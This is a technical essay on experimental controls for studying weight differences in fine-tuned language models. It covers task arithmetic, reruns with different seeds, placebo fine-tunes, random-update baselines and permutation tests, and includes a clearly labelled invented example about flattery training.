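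Ordinary task vectors work reasonably well even outside the linear range. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that this requires weight disentanglement, which means that on inputs from task 1, the model with both task vectors applied gives the same output as the model with only task 1's vector, and on inputs from neither task it gives the same output as the base model. They measure disentanglement error by counting how often predictions on one task's inputs change when they add the other task's vector. In CLIP, this error was small near the base model and rose when the vectors' scaling coefficients exceeded 1.

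This condition restates what successful addition requires without explaining why some models meet it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute it to pretraining. Networks trained from random weights reached 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding their task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as before training. Distance could also contribute to this failure, since training from random weights usually moves a network much further than fine-tuning does, and longer vectors have larger cross terms.

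The definition also assumes that the tasks have separate inputs. Satellite photographs and house numbers satisfy this, but "answer politely" and "answer in French" apply to the same prompts. Both edits are then supposed to change the output on those prompts, so the definition does not describe success.

### Linear features between fine-tuned models

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked inside the network instead of only at its outputs. Let F(θ) be the activations of one layer. For two models fine-tuned from one base on different tasks, they found that

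F(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ αF(θ₁) + (1 − α)F(θ₂)

in the layers they examined, for image networks and T5. They call this cross-task linearity. It can hold even where the loss is not flat between the models, because a model trained on one task may do badly on the other.

For subtraction, the same relation gives

F(θ₀ − λΔ) ≈ F(θ₀) − [F(θ₀ + λΔ) − F(θ₀)]

The bracket is the change in activations that fine-tuning produced, and negation subtracts an equal change from the base model's activations. Zhou and colleagues tested this by computing the right-hand side at one layer and feeding it through the remaining layers of the pretrained model. As λ rose, accuracy fell sharply on the target task but stayed nearly constant on the pretraining task, much as it did with the weight edit. Similarly, averaging the activations of two edited models gave one model that could do both tasks.

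They also bound the error for a single output by

½α(1 − α)K‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² + higher-order terms

where K is the largest curvature of the output at the base model. The proof assumes a smooth function and models close enough to the base for the higher-order terms to be small. In small image networks, longer pretraining brought the activations closer to the linear prediction, while the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. They left large language models to later work.

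This need not contradict the finding that fine-tuned CLIP is not linear, because the tangent approximation predicts a distant model from the slope at the base, whereas cross-task linearity predicts a midpoint from two known models. To second order, the tangent approximation's error is at most ½K‖Δ‖². The bound for cross-task linearity is half as large, ¼K‖Δ‖², when the task vectors are perpendicular and of equal length. Even when activations match closely, the remaining error can also change some answers.

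### Conditions under which addition and negation provably work

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, proved results for a nonlinear transformer, but a very small one, with one attention head and one layer. Each task asks whether an input contains more copies of a vector v or of −v, among other tokens that do not matter. The relation between two tasks is α = v₁·v₂, which is positive for aligned tasks, zero for unrelated ones and negative for contradictory ones. The edited model is θ₀ + Δ₁ + λΔ₂. With large enough batches and enough training steps:

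- The model does well on both tasks if α ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 1 − α + β, where β is a small constant. The extra error on task 1 is at most |λ|β.
- The model does well on task 1 and fails task 2 if the tasks are unrelated and λ ≤ 0, as long as |λ| is not too large. For contradictory tasks, λ must be in a negative range that depends on α. For aligned tasks, a suitable λ exists only if α is not close to 1.

For unrelated tasks, the second result holds even at λ = 0, where nothing is subtracted. The theory starts from random weights, so the model has never learned task 2 and fails it without any edit. The theorem therefore shows that subtraction does not spoil task 1, but not that it can remove an ability the model already has. Because it starts from random weights, the theory also cannot explain why pretraining seems to matter so much for real networks.

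Their first experiment has a related problem. Both tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones in coloured images. In task 1, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. Depending on the version of task 2, the colours were unrelated to the digits, followed the task 1 pattern for 90% of them, or reversed it for 95%. The last column of the table gives the scores of a rule that ignores the digit and answers "odd" for red and "even" for green.

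| Colours in task 2 | Best λ for forgetting task 2 | Accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 | Colour rule on tasks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −0.6 | 95.0% and 50.3% | 95% and 50% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% and 90.5% | 95% and 90% |
| Reversed | −1.0 | 94.2% and 5.0% | 95% and 5% |

The scores match the colour rule almost exactly, so the edited models probably relied on colour, which is enough for task 1. The 5% accuracy also doesn't indicate forgetting, because a model that had lost the ability would score about 50% when choosing between two answers.

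They fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion weights on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector trained on the first Harry Potter book alone. The overlap between the model's text and the original fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. As the theory predicts, the overlap fell more for the more closely related book. But the edit was hardly selective for someone who wanted to remove only the first book. Subtracting a random vector of the same size would help show how much of the 15% drop is general damage to the model.

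Task arithmetic methods continue to improve. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025), for instance, starts from models already edited with task vectors and further improves the results of both addition and negation. Higher scores alone do not establish what we can infer about a vector from an edit.

### What a successful edit proves

Subtracting a weight difference from its own fine-tuned model at λ = 1 restores the base model exactly, so if the behaviour disappears, this shows only that the base model did not have it. The test is more informative when the difference is applied to a different model, or when it is subtracted from the base model, which produces weights that training never reached.

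If subtracting a weight difference removes a behaviour, the difference as a whole has a causal effect on that behaviour in that model. The effect may not depend on the direction of the difference, however, because random noise of equal size may also remove the behaviour, as it did with arithmetic in Qwen3-0.6B.

The robot study shows why the effect of a random control vector needs to be measured. Subtracting one task's vector cut success on that task to 0% and left success on a control task at 100%. Subtracting a random vector of equal length reduced success on the target task by only about 25%, so the direction clearly mattered. But adding the target task's vector, which should have helped, left success at 50% on that task and 90% on the control task. Some of the loss in this model therefore comes from moving the weights so far, even in the direction learned by training on the task.

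Even if a vector outperforms a random one, its effect may not be specific to the content of the training data. The toxicity vector came from online comments, so it also includes changes that fine-tuning on any such comments would produce. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned another model on non-toxic comments from the same source, and its toxic outputs fell to 1.8%, so comment style alone does not raise toxicity. A full comparison would also subtract the non-toxic vector, because subtracting a vector need not have the opposite effect of adding it.

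### Why seed noise can spare an edit and ruin a comparison

Two weight differences can work almost equally well in an edit even if their cosine is low, because a cosine counts every weight equally, while an edit depends on how the vector changes the outputs. Suppose the weight differences from two fine-tuning runs of a model with a billion weights have a cosine of 0.05, so that 5% of each vector's squared length is shared and 95% is noise. If each vector has length 1, the shared part has length 0.22 and the noise 0.97. If the gradient of an output has length 1 and a cosine of 0.01 with the shared part, the shared part changes the output by 0.0022. Noise in a random direction typically changes it by 0.97/√(10⁹), or 0.00003, about 1.4% as much.

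Real seed noise is not spread evenly over all directions, and it changes some answers. Still, the calculation fits both the 25 combinations of seeds that gave similar accuracy and the Laya experiment, in which vectors from different seeds had a cosine of 0.04 or less but still transferred most of a skill to other runs.

Using one run's vector to edit another run tests this directly. Subtracting Δ₁ from the second fine-tuned model gives

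θ_base + (μ + ε₂) − (μ + ε₁) = θ_base + ε₂ − ε₁

If two fine-tuning runs produce weight differences Δ₁ and Δ₂, subtracting Δ₂ from the first fine-tuned model cancels their shared part μ and leaves the noise from both runs. If the behaviour disappears and other abilities survive, the shared part carried the behaviour and the noise was harmless. This can happen even when the cosine between Δ₁ and Δ₂ is low. But a comparison of their directions would then mostly reflect noise, making it a poor way to decide whether the two datasets had the same effect.

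### Following benchmark scores along two medical updates

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) applies weight edits to released models whose training outsiders cannot easily repeat. It studies two medical models, MedGemma-4B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, and the general-purpose models they were built from, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. On 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions, MedGemma scored 8.5 points higher than Gemma 3, and HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 4.5 points higher than Qwen2.5.

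The audit adds a fraction t of the weight difference to the parent, using only the language model's attention and feed-forward matrices. It reports retention, the share of the specialist's gain that the edited model achieves. At t = 1, retention was 0.974 for Gemma and 1.183 for Qwen. Values near 1 are unsurprising because the edited model then differs from the specialist only in parts such as the embeddings and normalization weights, but they show that those parts contribute little to the gain. Qwen's excess over 1 is within sampling error (95% interval 0.96 to 1.55).

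Applying half of the Gemma update kept 86% of the medical gain and avoided 74% of the losses on a set of non-medical tests. However, the audit had selected those tests because the specialist scored lower on them, so some of the losses were probably due to chance. Over all 7,325 non-medical questions, the specialist scored 0.9 points higher than its parent, with an interval that includes zero.

The feed-forward matrices alone retained more of the gain than the attention matrices alone. The feed-forward layers also contain most of the weights, so this result may not mean that medical knowledge lies in them. The audit therefore compared them with random selections from the same update, each repeated ten times.

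| Part of the update added to the parent | Retention, Gemma | Retention, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All attention and feed-forward matrices | 0.974 | 1.183 |
| Feed-forward matrices only | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Random selection, same number of weights | 0.814 | 1.115 |
| Random selection, same energy | 0.563 | 1.098 |
| Random selection, same number of matrices | 0.437 | 0.680 |

Whether the feed-forward matrices seem special depends on what the control matches. In Gemma, they did better than selections with equal energy but worse than selections with equally many weights. The paper concludes that neither family of matrices uniquely explains the gain.

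That conclusion seems right, but the control matched by number of weights is a weaker test than it looks. Feed-forward matrices hold 83% of the weights in Gemma's update, so any selection of that size must include at least about 80% of the feed-forward weights. The control's high score shows that swapping some feed-forward changes for attention changes does no harm, but not that the model could do without the feed-forward changes.

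The audit also removes one family of changes at a time from the full update. In Gemma, retention was 0.359 after removing the feed-forward changes and 0.699 after removing the attention changes. By the paper's formulas, removing the attention changes gives the same model as adding only the feed-forward changes, and the two Gemma values match. The two Qwen values should match as well, but they are reported as 0.756 and 1.024. The removal test may have started from the complete specialist, including the parts that the other test left out. The gap of 0.27 is only about 22 questions, which shows how uncertain these shares are when the total gain is 4.5 points.

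All the random selections come from the medical update, so they test where in the weights the gain lies, not whether medical content produced it. A parent fine-tuned on the same number of non-medical questions in the same format could show how much of the gain comes from practice with the format.

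## Experimental controls for weight-space research

Showing that a feature of a weight difference is reproducible, specific and causal takes three different comparisons, and the order matters. Reruns are wasted if the subtraction used the wrong base model, and a placebo run means little until reruns have shown how much runs vary. A sensible order is:

1. Confirm the base model and the number format of the weights.
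2. Repeat the recipe with several seeds, varying the adapter's starting values and the data order separately.
3. Train placebo fine-tunes with the same steps, tokens and format.
4. Measure loss barriers, and align units only if the base models differ.
5. Compare the similarity of runs within each condition with the similarity between conditions, using only pairs with different seeds.
6. Compare any edit with random updates of equal norm and spectrum, and with plain rescaling.
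7. Test the edit on runs that played no part in finding it.

Every step has at least a partial precedent. Altaf checked base models and number formats, trained placebos, and compared edits with random updates and plain rescaling. Khan and colleagues added vectors from one pair of runs to other runs. Three requirements are proposals: repeating the placebo as often as the real run, crossing adapter initializations with data orders when comparing weights, and testing cosine similarities by shuffling the labels of whole runs. Nobody seems to have applied all seven steps to one model.

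### Checks before any training

The cosine between two full sets of weights is a quick test of whether one model descends from another, and it exposed the mismatched OLMo 2 base model. But a high cosine alone does not identify the parent. The likely parent had a cosine of 0.995 with the fine-tuned model, while the last checkpoints of two other published runs reached 0.991. Researchers should therefore compare every published candidate and read the documentation.

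Researchers can check the number format by counting the weights that did not change during fine-tuning. In Altaf's final runs, which kept the weights in 32-bit format, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. A much larger share suggests that rounding removed part of the update.

### Seeds that control different things

Training software can have more than one seed. In an early run, Chen and colleagues set only the training program's seed, which controlled the data order but not the adapter's random starting matrix. In their later supervised fine-tuning (SFT) runs, they set the seed before building the model, so it controlled both. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* also used one seed for both.

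Changing the adapter's random starting matrix and the data order together gives a fair estimate of the total spread, but it doesn't show how much of a low cosine comes from the starting matrix. A small grid of three starting matrices and three data orders does show this. It gives nine runs and 36 pairs, of which nine share a starting matrix, nine share a data order, and 18 share neither. If the pairs that share a starting matrix are much more similar than the rest, differences between the starting matrices are obscuring part of what the runs have in common. Only the 18 pairs that share neither belong in the rerun band, the range of differences between repeated runs.

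Testing one model on more questions cannot replace these reruns. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which covers only the sampling of test questions.

### A rerun band for three kinds of training

Chen and colleagues made the most thorough comparison with reruns so far, although they compared activations and not weights. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to write function calls, which are correctly formatted requests to a computer program, in three ways:

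- SFT trained rank-16 adapters on 900 examples for 29 steps.
- DPO trained adapters of the same shape on 398 pairs of a correct and an incorrect call, for 12, 29 or 60 steps.
- GRPO trained all the weights by reinforcement learning for 100 to 300 steps.

To compare two models, they ran both on 500 pieces of general text and recorded activations in layers 14 and 22. A sparse autoencoder, trained only on the base model, turned each set of activations into a few active features out of 32,768. The strength of a link between a feature in layer 14 and one in layer 22 was the average product of their activations. They kept each model's 10,000 strongest links and measured distance as

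D = 1 − (links in both models) / (links in either model)

A run counted as outside the band if its distance from the base model exceeded the largest distance between two runs of the same recipe.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
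| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

The SFT result held up in several further tests on general text. Full fine-tuning on the same data moved the model 0.31 to 0.32 from the base, while its reruns were 0.10 to 0.13 apart. SFT also stood out when random directions replaced the autoencoder's features, so the detection did not depend on what the autoencoder learned. But on function-calling prompts, SFT did not stand out from the spread between GRPO runs, which was about 25 times as wide as on general text. Chen and colleagues call this test uninformative.

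The DPO runs are close to the edge of their band, so small technical choices can change how many fall outside it. Chen and colleagues first found 0, 2 and 4 runs outside the band at 12, 29 and 60 steps, and concluded that the effect grew with training. They later found they had analysed some models on different types of graphics processor. Repeating the analysis of one model on another type shifted its links by 0.030 to 0.037, about as much as changing the seed did. When they used one type for all the models, the counts became 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim. The DPO runs had also all used the same data order. In four new runs with shuffled data, the band widened and no run fell outside it.

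Training can change a model's behavior and still give a result inside the band. GRPO raised accuracy on function calls from 53% to about 89%, compared with 64% after SFT, yet all of its runs stayed inside the band. The band was wider than it would have been if the runs had differed only in seed, because they also differed in length and one had a modified reward. A change shared by all the runs could also be too small to detect against the differences between them. Chen and colleagues therefore call the result a non-detection.

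At 29 steps, the SFT and DPO distances from the base model do not overlap. However, SFT used ten times DPO's learning rate, different data and some dropout, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

### What the causal test left unconfirmed

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the moved links mattered to the computation. They took the layer-14 features whose links appeared only in the SFT model's graph, replaced their contributions with those from another prompt, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They ran the test on 4,816 new prompts, keeping the 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 strongest links. In the SFT model, the average effect of these features was 37, 22 and 12 times that of random features that were active about as often. With 10,000 links, the ratio of medians was only 3.5, so a minority of prompts accounts for much of the average.

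With 5,000 links, replacing these features changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.55 in the SFT model and 0.58 in the base model, so the large effect in the SFT model does not show that SFT gave them a new role. The planned test compared them with features whose links appeared only in the base model's graph. If training had changed the mechanism, the SFT features should have gained importance relative to the base features. Their relative importance fell slightly with 5,000 and 10,000 links. The comparison with 2,000 links was invalid because the base features mattered less than random ones even in the base model.

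### What a few reruns can prove

The base model lay 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between the four SFT reruns, but four reruns can support only a weak statistical claim, however large the effect.

Suppose that fine-tuning changes a model no more than a rerun does, so that the base model and its k reruns are k + 1 interchangeable checkpoints. Call a checkpoint the odd one out if it is further from every other checkpoint than any two of the others are from each other. Two checkpoints, A and C, cannot both be odd ones out. For any third checkpoint G, the distance from A to G would have to be greater than the distance from C to G, and also smaller. At most one of the k + 1 checkpoints can be the odd one out, and each has the same chance, so the base model has a probability of at most

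p = 1/(k + 1)

With four reruns, the lowest possible p-value is 1/5, or 0.20. Reaching p = 0.05 requires 19 reruns, all outside the band. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, and all 20 were outside the band, which gives p = 1/21, or 0.048.

Ten runs form 45 pairs, but one unusual run affects nine of them, so the pairs are not independent samples. Treating them as independent would give a minimum p-value of 1/46, when the minimum for ten runs is 1/11.

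Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. With four runs of each, a researcher can measure how far all eight models are from the base. If the recipes have the same effect, every set of four models is equally likely to be the four furthest away. There are 70 such sets, and two of them separate the recipes completely, so complete separation gives p = 2/70, or about 0.029. With three runs of each, it gives 2/20, or 0.10. If the researcher correctly predicts in advance which recipe moves the model further, three runs of each can give 1/20, or 0.05.

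The rerun band also needs care when the distance is measured between weights. If μ is the shared part of the weight difference and the run-specific parts ε are perpendicular and equal in length, the two squared distances are

base to run: ‖μ‖² + ‖ε‖²

run to run: 2‖ε‖²

The first is larger only if ‖μ‖² exceeds ‖ε‖², which requires the cosine between reruns to be above 0.5. Laya's plain runs had a cosine of 0.42, and Altaf's instruction runs had cosines of 0.19 and 0.42, so all of these runs would fall inside their bands even though they share a real change. For weights, comparing the cosine between reruns with the cosine between real and placebo runs is better.

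### Designing a placebo

The best placebo usually uses the same prompts, with answers rewritten to the same length and layout but without the behaviour under study. This matches tokens and training steps automatically. A placebo made from different texts may match only one of them. For the same number of tokens, Altaf's code runs took about 700 steps and his instruction runs about 1,850, so matching the steps required about 2.5 times as many code tokens. If a finding holds against both a token-matched placebo and a step-matched one, neither mismatch can explain it.

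Another control keeps the same kind of training examples but breaks the relation the model is meant to learn. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) tested whether small code models could learn from descriptions of their own errors. İşcan trained one adapter on the real errors and a placebo adapter on the same kind of examples with the errors assigned to the wrong tasks. İşcan set two criteria in advance: the real adapter had to beat the model without an adapter, and then the placebo. With four attempts per problem, the real adapter and the model without an adapter each passed the visible tests on 8 problems, while the placebo passed them on 10. The real adapter therefore failed the first criterion. These numbers are too small to show that the placebo was better, or that the three were equal.

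Data can differ in ways nobody intended. In the first version of Chen and colleagues' DPO data, the rejected answers averaged 400 characters and the preferred ones 76. None of the rejected answers was a function call, because the model had written out its reasoning instead. Training on these pairs would have taught format more than correctness, yet all 900 passed the planned check that the two answers differ. A stricter check would train a simple classifier on length and layout alone. If the classifier can tell real examples from placebo examples, the two sets do not match.

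A placebo can also have strong effects. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 29.1 points. Random rewards, the placebo, raised it by 21.4. Only about 8 points of the gain therefore depended on the rewards being correct, which an experiment without the placebo would not have shown. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test before, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another is that the training method amplifies behaviors the model already has.

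In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards again helped this Qwen model but not Llama, and they barely helped the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model. A placebo run must therefore start from the same checkpoint as the real runs.

The placebo run also needs to be repeated. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports 32 runs per condition with random rewards. In one condition, an OLMo 2 model trained on prompts made of a maths instruction and random tokens, and its accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. A researcher who compared one real run with one placebo run could easily have picked an unusual placebo, so the comparison should use the averages of equal numbers of real and placebo runs.

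### Weak and strong comparisons

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar failure in a language model with random weights. The model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews contained directions that correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier used the activations to predict this better than chance. The paper recommends running every method on a randomized network, but calls this a low bar. The bar is very low for weight differences, because the changes from almost any training have more structure than noise, as does the difference between two unrelated trained models.

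Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) used another weak comparison in *Delta-Crosscoder*. Their method learns one set of features from the activations of two models and gives each feature a separate vector for each model. If a feature is equally strong in both models, each model's vector has a 0.5 share of the two vectors' combined length. When they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the shares stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, which they take as evidence that the method does not produce false findings. But identical copies do not differ at all, so the test cannot show how the method responds to seed noise. Comparing two fine-tunes that differ only in the seed would show this.

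Splitting a weight difference into a generic part, a recipe-specific part and run-specific noise shows what each comparison can rule out.

| Comparison | What differs between the models | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | Nothing | The method finds changes where there are none |
| Base and base plus a random update | Noise without training | Any change of this size would do |
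| Two runs of one recipe | Run-specific noise | Another seed would give an equally large result |
| Base and placebo, over several seeds | Generic change and noise | Other training would give the same result |

Researchers can also test claims about what a direction means by shuffling labels. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests whether a model's token vectors reflect categories of words by comparing each category with random tokens of similar frequency, length and vector size. It uses 20 random draws, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, the same as for 20 reruns. But shuffling labels tests the categories in one checkpoint, not what the training recipe does, which is what reruns test.

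### Comparing runs within and between conditions

Before comparing directions, a researcher should check for loss barriers between the runs and at the average of all their weights. If there are barriers, the researcher should only compare runs within the same basin. Runs fine-tuned from the same base model don't need permutation alignment. If the base models differ, the researcher should compute the alignment from the base weights and run the same alignment search on unrelated models as a baseline.

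The main comparison is between the average similarity of runs in the same condition and that of runs in different conditions. Altaf's results on the strongest output directions show why both averages are necessary. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, two runs on different kinds of data had an overlap of 0.20 to 0.22, while random directions gave 0.02 to 0.04. Most of that overlap came from training in general, since reruns on the same kind of data overlapped by only 0.26 to 0.32. On SmolLM2-360M, the overlap was 0.12 to 0.13 for different kinds of data and 0.34 to 0.51 for the same kind, so the data mattered much more.

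The two models in every compared pair need different adapter initializations and different data orders. Otherwise, models trained under different conditions with the same seed can look more alike than models trained under the same condition with different seeds.

For a significance test, calculate

T = (average cosine within conditions) − (average cosine between conditions)

and recalculate it for every way of dividing the runs into two groups of the same sizes. Four real runs and four placebos allow 35 different divisions, because exchanging the names of the groups does not change T. If the true division gives the highest value, p = 1/35, or 0.029. With three of each there are only ten divisions, so p cannot fall below 0.10.

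### Testing an edit

A random control update should have the same singular values as the edit in every matrix. Replacing U and V in the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of each matrix of the edit with random matrices of the same shape with orthonormal columns produces such an update. This preserves the norm and every measure of rank and changes only the directions. A single random update is a poor control because its effect varies from draw to draw. An edit that outperforms all 19 of 19 draws reaches p = 1/20, and no further training is necessary.

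Plain rescaling moves the fine-tuned model straight back towards its base by the same distance as the edit being tested. This often removes a behaviour, so an edit meant to remove it is interesting only if it preserves more of the model's other learning than rescaling does. In Altaf's tests on school maths, shrinking the whole update evenly did better than choosing which directions to shrink.

Researchers usually test edits at several layers and strengths, using several measures. If no edit had any effect, thirty comparisons at the 0.05 level would still produce 1.5 false positives on average. Altaf warns about this problem in his own tables of edits. Researchers can address it by choosing all settings on one set of runs and testing the final edit once on new ones. İşcan does not count an effect as a finding until it recurs with new seeds and newly generated answers.

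### An invented study from cosines to verdict

All numbers in this example are invented. A team fine-tunes a chat model on answers that flatter the user. Each answer starts with a one-line summary, a layout the base model rarely uses. The placebo dataset has the same questions and layout but no flattery. The team uses full fine-tuning for four runs on the flattering answers and four on the placebo data, each with a different seed, and finds no loss barriers.

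The average cosine is 0.20 between real runs, 0.18 between placebos and 0.15 between a real run and a placebo. Every cosine within a condition is higher than every cosine between conditions, so p = 1/35. A colleague who had seen only one real run and one placebo might have concluded from the cosine of 0.15 that they learned unrelated things. Correcting for noise gives

0.15 / √(0.20 × 0.18) = 0.79

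so the shared parts of the two recipes are in fact very similar. The effect of flattery is a small addition to a large common change.

The team subtracts the mean placebo update from the mean real update to get an edit, D. If each run's update has length 1, the true difference between the recipes has squared length 0.20 + 0.18 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.08. The noise left after averaging has squared length (0.80 + 0.82)/4 = 0.405. So only 16% of D's squared length is signal, and its cosine with the true difference is 0.41. Interpreting D's strongest direction as "the flattery direction" would be premature. Raising the cosine to 0.71 would take about 20 runs of each kind.

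D may still work as an edit. To test this, the team trains three new real runs and subtracts D from each, then repeats the test with 39 random updates that have the same spectrum as D. D has length 0.70, so the matching rescaling shrinks each new run's update to 30% of its original length.

| Models | Flattering answers | Answers with the layout | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New real runs, unedited | 64% | 97% | 70% |
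| D subtracted | 22% | 95% | 69% |
| Random updates, average of 39 | 60% | 92% | 66% |
| Update shrunk to 30% | 20% | 41% | 71% |
| Placebo runs | 13% | 97% | 70% |

None of the random updates reduces flattery as much as D, so p = 1/40. Shrinking removes slightly more flattery than the edit, but it also removes more than half of the layout, so the edit is better at separating flattery from layout.

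The study found that flattery training reproducibly changes the weights of this base model, that part of the change is specific to flattery compared with this placebo, and that D reduces flattery in new runs. It doesn't show which part of D reduces flattery, or that D would do so in a model with another base. If the cosine between real runs and placebos had also been about 0.20, the change would still have been reproducible, but the cosines would have given no evidence that any of it was specific to flattery.

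### Minimum controls for each claim

| Claim | Minimum controls | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible: the feature recurs with a new seed | Reruns with new adapter starts and data orders, all measured on the same hardware | At least 4 to estimate the spread; 19 for p = 0.05 against the base |
| Specific: other training does not produce it | Placebos from the same base with matching steps, tokens and format; labels shuffled over whole runs | 4 real and 4 placebo |
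| Causal in one model: editing it changes the behaviour | At least 19 random updates of equal norm and spectrum; plain rescaling; tests of other abilities | 1 |
| Causal for a recipe: the edit works in new runs | The controls for one model, with all settings fixed before the test | The runs used to find the edit, plus at least 3 new ones |
| Transferable: the edit works on another base | Alignment fitted to the base weights; a randomly reordered copy of the edit; a comparison of outputs | Several bases from different pretraining seeds |

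Four reruns and three new runs are practical suggestions, not statistical thresholds. For small models, these runs take a modest amount of compute. Chen and colleagues estimate that their original experiments, before the 20-run extension, took about 35 hours on one GPU, though they are unsure whether this includes the GRPO training.

### With only one released checkpoint

Researchers who have only a released model and its base can test a causal claim about that model without any training. They can confirm that the base is the model's parent, count unchanged weights, apply the edit, and compare it with 19 or more random updates and with plain rescaling.

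Researchers who have only one released model from a training recipe cannot measure the recipe's seed noise, and related releases help only a little. Chen and colleagues examined Tulu 3, a public series of models from successive training stages, and found two reinforcement learning runs that started from the same DPO model. The two runs used different methods, and even two runs of the same recipe could not have given a p-value below 1/3. Noise measured on a different recipe is not a substitute, so Chen and colleagues chose not to use the spread among their small DPO adapters to estimate the noise in Tulu 3's DPO stage, which trained all the weights on 271,000 pairs.

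A few low-compute placebo fine-tunes of the public base model are still worthwhile because they can refute a claim of specificity. If fine-tuning on ordinary text in the same chat format produces the supposed signature, the signature is not specific to the behaviour. If it doesn't, the signature could still come from the released model's longer training or different data.

Researchers can also have the released model answer new prompts and fine-tune several copies of the base model on the answers. This approximates the missing training recipe, but it makes features more likely to recur because, as in subliminal learning, a student that starts from the teacher's base tends to move towards the teacher's weights, perhaps including some of its seed noise. A feature that doesn't recur in students that have learned the behaviour is probably not necessary for it, but recurrence doesn't show that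 a feature is necessary, since the students may only have copied it from the teacher.
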